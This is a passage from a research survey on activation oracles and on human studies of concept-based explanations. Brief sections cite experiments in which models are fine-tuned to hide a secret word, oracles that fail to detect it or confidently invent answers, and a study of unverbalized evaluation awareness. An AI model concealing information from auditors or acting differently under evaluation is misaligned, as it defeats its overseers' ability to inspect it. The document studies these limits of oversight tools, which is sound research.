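Subtracting an activation resembles "not" only when the property is there to remove. "King" includes being male, so subtracting "man" cancels that part. But suppose one number in an activation measures stripes and another measures horse shape. "Horse" is (0, 1) and "stripes" is (1, 0), so "horse minus stripes" is (−1, 1). An ordinary brown horse has no stripes, so it is at (0, 1). It must match a question that asks for "horse" and "not stripes", but the subtraction gives a different activation.

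Nothing in the test corresponds to "or". "Striped or horse-shaped" is true of a tiger, a brown horse and a zebra, but a sum is a single point that, as with additive concept vectors, best describes something with both properties. A description also doesn't give a yes-or-no answer, since it might contain the word "zebra" without settling whether the studied model represents the animal in the note as striped.

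In this experiment, the researchers combined the concepts by arithmetic before giving the result to the verbalizer. Someone who types "Is the animal striped and not horse-shaped?" into an oracle relies on the oracle to combine them. In the tests described above, oracles had to report one thing at a time, such as a secret word, a persona or a favourite food, so their scores provide little evidence of whether an oracle can handle words like "and" and "not".

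### Blind spots

An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is plainly in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles trained on a fine-tuned model were worse at reading it than oracles trained on the original model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book) while giving hints about it, and trained oracles on the activations of these copies or of the original model. The table shows how often each kind of oracle recovered the hidden word in the setting where the effect was clearest.

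| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A linear probe could still recover the word from the oracle's own activations at a late layer, so the failure arose between that layer and the written answer. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training activation and never helped with any training question. Every oracle did worse on copies trained to refuse outright instead of hinting, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

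Bersia and Gaintseva also fine-tuned a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle from the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle from the "moon" copy did the reverse. An auditor who relied on either one could easily have concluded that the model was hiding one word rather than two. When both concepts are present, an oracle that misses one will give the wrong answer to "are both there?", however well it detects the other.

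### How far to trust the oracle's confidence

An oracle that is often wrong would still be useful if its confidence showed which answers were likely to be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train theirs to express uncertainty, and they warn that it frequently answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways of measuring confidence on four oracles. The task was again to name a secret word, this time one of 20, with 6,000 trials for each method and oracle.

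The table gives the range across the four oracles for three of the methods. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. An oracle that is always 90% confident and right 30% of the time has an error of 0.6. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

| Where the confidence comes from | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
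|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Share of 20 sampled answers that agree | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence score an oracle writes is no guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right in 22% of trials. Agreement among repeated answers is much more informative, but it requires asking the question 20 times. The best results came from comparing the probabilities the oracle gave to each candidate on a fixed list, rather than letting it write freely. The most confident half of those answers was right at least 90% of the time. Most of the wrong free answers named no candidate and offered words such as "secret" or "password", so a fixed list removed many of the mistakes.

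A question that combines only a few concepts can take this form. The zoologist can offer the oracle four answers (striped only, horse-shaped only, both, neither) and compare the probabilities it gives them, instead of asking it to describe the animal. Torrielli and colleagues tested only single words, so the zoologist would have to measure accuracy and calibration again for these four answers.

### Free wording and a fixed meaning

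These methods are attractive mainly because people can ask about things for which nobody has made a vector. Pan and colleagues' copy of the model could name a scientist without being trained on a list of scientists, whereas a probe needs examples of each one. A non-specialist can also ask a follow-up question without knowing what a layer is.

A question in ordinary language can have more than one meaning. The formula "stripes AND horse shape" has one definition, and a person can look up which part failed. An oracle may take the same words to mean that both properties occur somewhere in the note, that one animal has both, or that the animal resembles a typical striped horse, and its "yes" doesn't show which meaning it used. Simple rewordings also moved test scores by about 10% in either direction for oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained.

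Fluency makes wrong answers harder to notice. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, then confidently made things up when the researchers pressed for detail. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, in which the oracle works out roughly what text surrounded the activation and answers from that, as a person could by reading the text. Better training data helps somewhat. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) replaced Pan and colleagues' questions with ones about how a model's written reasoning continues, which raised the average score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

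The oracle is also a capable language model, so it can answer from general knowledge instead of from the activations. Suppose the studied model reads a field note about a zebra foal born almost without stripes, and a zoologist asks the oracle whether the animal is striped. If the oracle recovers only "zebra" from the activations, it can confidently answer "yes" because zebras usually have stripes, even though the studied model may correctly represent that this one has almost none. This problem is worst for concepts that usually occur together, which are the ones people tend to combine in a question.

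### Checking an answer

The zoologist can start with notes whose content is known. Four kinds of animal are enough to tell whether the oracle distinguishes the connectives.

| The note describes | Striped and horse-shaped? | Striped or horse-shaped? | Horse-shaped and not striped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A zebra | Yes | Yes | No |
| A brown horse | No | Yes | Yes |
| A tiger | No | Yes | No |
| A bear | No | No | No |

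An oracle that answers "yes" whenever it finds either concept is right on every question in the middle column, but on only half of those in the other two. The notes should also include cases where general knowledge gives the wrong answer, like the foal.

Researchers should then ask the oracle the same question with an activation from an unrelated note. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the question or from the oracle's general knowledge. It is also useful to give the text of the original note to an ordinary language model. If that model does as well as the oracle, the oracle's success is no evidence that it extracted anything from the activation beyond what is in the text.

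The effect of a question's wording needs a separate check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, repeated the question with the two options swapped, and averaged the difference between the two words' scores over both orders. The zoologist can likewise average over different orders of the four answers about the animal and over several phrasings of the question.

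To look for the oracle's blind spots, the zoologist can train a probe for each concept and compare its results with the oracle's answers about that concept alone. If the probe finds stripes and the oracle doesn't, the oracle's answer about the combination is suspect too. A second oracle, trained on an earlier version of the model, can help if the model learned the concept after that version.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims in an autoencoder's description are more often true when they recur at neighbouring tokens. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

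These checks all test what an activation contains, not whether the model uses it. The reconstructor makes it possible to test that directly. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit words in the description of its activation with words about a mouse. They rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then steered the model along the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

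The zoologist could edit "striped" and "horse-shaped" in a description in the same way, first separately and then together, and record whether the species label changes. This would use ordinary words to test whether the network relies on those concepts. But the rebuilt activations are approximate, so the edits need to be compared with real notes, like any other erasure.

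## Testing whether people can use the answers

The checks described so far compare an answer with the network. They don't show whether someone who reads "the label needs both stripes and a horse shape" will understand it or correctly predict what the network does with the next photograph. Researchers have to test that with people, and their experiments mostly follow four designs.

| What participants do | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
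|---|---|---|
| Name a concept, match an example to it, or spot the example that doesn't belong | People see what the examples have in common | Whether the network uses the concept |
| Rate an explanation, for example for clarity | People find the explanation convincing | Whether it is true, and whether they understood it |
| Predict what the network will output | People can anticipate the network | Whether the explanation helped, unless another group predicts without it |
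| Make a decision with the network's help | Decisions improve | Whether people learned how the network works, or only when to trust it |

### Recognising a concept

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues showed 41 people photographs with one region highlighted. Beside each photograph were example images of five concepts that a discovery method had found for the same class, such as zebras. Participants chose the concept that the region belonged to, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 70% of the time with concepts from the researchers' own method, 43% with an earlier method called ACE and 31% with another, MCD.

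Participants said they recognised 50% of MCD's concepts, slightly more than ACE's 46%. But MCD's concepts for one class looked so alike that people often mixed them up, and a question that combines two concepts makes little sense to someone who can't tell them apart.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with 58 people. Its own method scored 72%, ACE 58% and MCD 34%. Both studies explained a ResNet-50 trained on the same large photograph collection, yet ACE's score differed by 15 points. Scores evidently depend on which classes, images and participants the researchers use, so they are hard to compare across studies.

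### Rating an explanation

Ratings are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. For each concept, one group saw the responsible pixels highlighted and another did not. The average rating for concepts from early layers was about half a point higher with highlighting. However, the comparison they plot covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and low scores tend to rise on a second measurement anyway.

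Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested concepts that combine two properties. Thirty-three people saw 60 railway scenes that an AI system had supposedly classified as dangerous or not dangerous. Each scene came with a "concept", a set of five image snippets that supposedly showed what the system had seen. There was no real system. Müller had chosen every snippet by hand to control how well it matched the scene in what the person was doing and where the person was relative to the tracks. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

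| Type of concept | Snippets for a scene with a person walking on the tracks | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, but not always on tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Müller expected generalisations to score as well as precise matches, since a system that ignores the exact action but keeps the position has learned what makes the scene dangerous. Generalisations scored lower than precise matches, and no better than snippets that all showed the same wrong action. Participants noticed when the relation to the tracks was wrong, but they gave no credit for a useful generalisation.

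*CFM* (2026), which describes an image model built on discovered concepts, mentions a similar pattern. Crowd workers found general concepts less consistent than specific ones, because the images that activate general concepts vary more. A zoologist's colleagues might likewise give a good "horse shape" concept a low rating because its examples show horses grazing, galloping and lying down.

The participants also wrote a name for each concept. For precise concepts, 94% of the names mentioned the relation to the tracks, but only 56% mentioned the action. So at least 44% of the names left out half of the combination, usually by shortening "person walking on tracks" to "person on tracks". The shorter name is a sensible summary if only danger matters, but anyone who later uses it in a question will be asking about a different concept.

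Ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the decision. When the system called a scene dangerous, participants who agreed gave precise concepts a score of 91, while those who disagreed gave them 41. The instructions allowed this, but it means researchers can't tell from such a score how good the explanation was.

*LLEXICORP* (2025) has people rate the five most relevant concepts for each image separately, then rate a summary in which ChatGPT combines them. One questionnaire item asks whether the summary contains only information from the separate descriptions. This item can expose an invented concept but not a wrong connective, so a summary that changes "stripes or a horse shape" to "stripes and a horse shape" would pass.

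### Predicting the network's output

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, tested the same explanations with several study designs, so the designs can be compared. Their method, ECO-Concept, builds a text classifier on concepts that it discovers during training. In one task, participants saw four texts and picked the one that didn't belong to the concept. In another, they read a text with its explanation and predicted the classifier's output. The table gives the share of correct answers for classifiers of beer reviews and news articles.

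| Explanation | Odd one out, beer | Prediction, beer | Odd one out, news | Prediction, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81% | | 71% |
| ConceptSHAP | 48% | 83% | 68% | 78% |
| ProtoTEx | 50% | 95% | 75% | 78% |
| Cockatiel | 63% | 97% | 77% | 83% |
| ECO-Concept | 75% | 98% | 90% | 87% |

With ProtoTEx, people found the odd text out only half the time for beer reviews, where guessing would give 25%, but they predicted the output correctly 95% of the time. The difference is probably because the explanation was for the same text whose label people were predicting, so a few highlighted words could reveal the label to someone who hadn't understood the concept.

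A stricter design takes the explanation away before the test. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed participants example photographs with the network's outputs, and four of the five groups also saw explanations. All participants then predicted the output for new photographs without explanations. The data come from 465 people, and the table shows average accuracy over three sessions.

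| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 89% | 86% |
| Saliency maps | 63% | 89% | 80% |
| ACE | 69% | 86% | 80% |
| CRAFT | 61% | 89% | 78% |
| VisionLogic | 85% | 98% | 84% |

People did significantly better with VisionLogic than in any other condition on huskies and wolves, a pair chosen to test whether they could detect a bias in the network. On the same pair, people who saw CRAFT's concepts did worse, on average, than people who saw only the outputs. On otters and beavers, people did significantly better with VisionLogic than with ACE or CRAFT. On the foxes, people did no better with any of the explanations than without one.

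VisionLogic looks for a small set of features that is enough to reproduce the network's prediction, much like an abductive explanation, which uses concepts. But the test photographs were ordinary pictures of the same two animals. A participant who had learned one distinguishing cue could do well without knowing how several cues combine, so these results don't show that people can use an answer that combines several features.

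*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes another useful control, in which the same participants predict a model's behaviour before and after they see an explanation. The participants were human users and language models. Language models are cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanation, so their success doesn't guarantee that a person would succeed.

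In all five studies where researchers compared their own new method with older ones on people, the new method did best overall. This is partly because researchers rarely publish a method that does worse than its competitors, but they also choose the images, the questions and the competitors' settings. Neither Müller nor Ramaswamy and colleagues, in an older and much cited study, had a method to promote, and both found less than the theory predicted.

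### How many concepts people can handle

In 2023, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people cope with longer lists of concepts. They recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning, and assigned each to explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or to example photographs without concepts. Each explanation gave a weighted sum of concepts for each of four scene classes. For each of ten images, participants ticked the concepts they could see, the interface added up the class scores, and participants chose the class they thought the network had predicted.

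| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17 s | 28 s | 46 s | 12 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people ticked | 72% | 61% | 57% | |
| Accuracy of the predicted class | 65% | 63% | 64% | 60% |

The concept explanations gave little or no advantage over example photographs. In the accuracy row, each person's answer in the concept groups is the class with the highest total, which the interface computed from the concepts they ticked. The row therefore measures how well people recognised the concepts, not how well they combined them.

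In a second task, participants saw how much accuracy an explanation gained with more concepts and chose the length they preferred. Of these participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32, while some methods at the time used hundreds or thousands. That limit is based mostly on preferences. Nobody had to work with more than 32 concepts, and recognition had already fallen between 8 and 16, so the data show a gradual decline rather than a sharp drop at 32.

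The decline is steeper for combinations. If a person has a 72% chance of spotting each concept that is present, and the errors are independent, they have a 51% chance of spotting both concepts in a pair. At 57% per concept, this falls to 32%. Listing the pairs doesn't help, because 32 concepts make 496 pairs and a search for explanations can return thousands of sets.

### Working with a network that shows its concepts

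Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models as advisers in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Participants could see the model's concept scores and, in many groups, change them with sliders, which immediately updated the predicted label.

Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology, both consultants and trainees, each diagnosed ten skin images. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about 70% of the images. The seven doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and the other five 78.0%, which is no real difference in so small a group. All twelve saw concept scores, so the study can't show what the scores contributed.

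In the other study, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. In this card game, players decide whether to take another card, stop, or give up for a smaller loss. The concepts included the player's total, the dealer's first card and whether the player held an ace worth 11. The right move depends on a combination of these. With a total of 13, for example, standard strategy is to stop if the dealer shows a 6 but to take another card if the dealer shows a 10.

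Half of the participants had an accurate model, and the others had one that often misread aces and sevens. The table gives the share of moves that matched the best move, leaving out the groups that also saw saliency maps.

| What participants had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and concept scores | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders too, but didn't use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
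| Sliders too, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Without any model, accuracy was 74.4%. Concept scores improved on plain advice by a small but statistically significant margin (p = 0.042). Using the sliders did not significantly improve accuracy, but players agreed with the model more when they used them. Furby and colleagues see a risk of over-trust, since players with the accurate model agreed with it more after using the sliders but did not choose better moves.

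The comparison between people who did and didn't use the sliders is weak evidence, because participants chose whether to use them. Dermatologists who moved a slider initially agreed with the model on 66% of those images, compared with 82% of images where nobody moved one. Furby and colleagues read this as a sign that the sliders help people trust the model about as much as it deserves, but people may equally have used the sliders when they already doubted the label.

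Participants' corrections worked less well than the automatic ones in Koh and colleagues' tests. The concept scores often became more accurate, but the labels mostly didn't, except with the inaccurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between how people and the model weigh the concepts. For example, a player could know what "ace" means and still be wrong about how the model uses it.

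### Asking one's own questions

Moving two or three sliders is a multi-concept change question, and the published experiments come no closer to having people ask their own. On images where they changed anything, the dermatologists changed 2.5 concepts on average and the blackjack players changed 2.4. About half of the dermatologists' changes and two thirds of the players' were kinds that Furby and colleagues associate with exploring, such as setting a concept to a middling value or changing it more than once. The label changed after 14 of 93 changes in the skin study and 29 of 243 in the blackjack study.

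But participants only had to read the new label. Nobody asked them to predict it beforehand, or to say afterwards which combination of concepts the model needed. Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders moved one, so many never asked the network anything.

Two experiments with chat interfaces had participants ask questions about an existing explanation. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants had to ask a chat system at least five questions about each of two sample applicants before they took a test on the explanation. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), a third of the participants discussed the explanation with a chat agent to clear up doubts, and the researchers measured understanding before and after the conversation. Participants may well mention several features in one question, but the experiments don't measure whether they can find out how concepts combine in the network.

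*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reports preliminary results and concludes that the effect of conversational explanations on objective performance remains open. The planned full study will include a group without assistance, and comprehension questions meant to separate knowledge of the model from ordinary intuition about the subject.

No published experiment appears to test directly whether people can ask a network their own multi-concept questions and use the answers. The studies with sliders and chat interfaces each cover part of the task.

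### A test of multi-concept answers

The missing experiment would give some people one-concept answers and others multi-concept answers, then ask both groups to predict the network's output for combinations they haven't seen. It needs networks for which the two kinds of answer differ. Suppose researchers train four small classifiers on generated pictures in which stripes, horse shape and grass vary independently. The table shows what erasure would reveal about each classifier, starting from a picture of a zebra on grass, and what that classifier would output for two new pictures.

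| The network outputs "zebra" if it detects | Single concepts whose erasure changes the label | Pairs that change it only together | Striped deckchair indoors | Plain deckchair on a lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Stripes | None | Zebra | Not zebra |
| Stripes, and either a horse shape or grass | Stripes | Horse shape and grass | Not zebra | Not zebra |
| Stripes or a horse shape | None | Stripes and horse shape | Zebra | Not zebra |
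| Any of the three | None | None | Zebra | Zebra |

The first two networks give identical one-concept answers, and so do the last two. A participant who knows only those answers has to guess about the striped deckchair for the first two networks and the plain deckchair for the last two. A participant who also knows the two-concept answers can work out both.

One group would see example pictures with the network's outputs. A second group would also see the result of erasing each concept separately, and a third group would see the results of erasing pairs as well. The pair results give the third group more to learn from, so the second group should get results for additional pictures until the two groups have read the same number. None of the examples should show a combination that appears in the test.

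As in the VisionLogic study, the explanations should disappear before the test. Participants would then see new pictures, tick which of the three concepts each contains, and predict the network's label. The ticks show whether a wrong prediction came from missing a concept, such as the grass, or from seeing it and drawing the wrong conclusion. A prediction is correct if it matches the network's output, even if training didn't quite produce the intended rule.

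The test should also use pictures whose labels people can't reliably predict by common sense. People who saw no explanation were right 89% of the time about otters and beavers, which left little room for any explanation to help. Researchers could choose pictures that the network labels correctly only half the time. A few pictures of a plain horse beside a striped deckchair would show whether people expect the network to keep track of which object has the stripes.

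The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose one-concept answers lead to 65% correct predictions, roughly the figure in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, and a rise to 75% would matter. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 326

independent answers. Several answers from one person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the total has to grow by a factor of

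1 + (m − 1)ρ

Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants judged ten images each, and their accuracy with eight concepts had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If each person's ten answers were independent, the standard deviation would be about 15 points. If the excess comes from differences between people, the correlation between answers from the same person, ρ, is about 0.17. With 20 answers per person, each group would then need about 1,380 answers, or 69 people.

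Two more groups would test whether choosing the questions themselves helps people. People in one group would choose which concepts to erase, with sliders or by typing a question, and get the network's new label each time. Each person in the other group would see the questions and answers of one partner in the first group, without choosing anything. Five groups of this size come to about 345 people.

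The record of questions would show where people go wrong. In the second network, a participant who erases the horse shape alone and then the grass alone will find that neither changes the label, and may stop there. Erasing both at once would be more informative. If most people never try this, the interface should suggest it. If they try it and still expect the network to call the indoor deckchair a zebra, they have misunderstood the answer, and better wording or a picture of the result may help. If their partners predict as well as they do, the benefit comes from the answers, and a program could choose the questions.

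Someone who did not develop the erasure method should run the experiment, and should publish the pictures and the planned analysis before recruiting participants.
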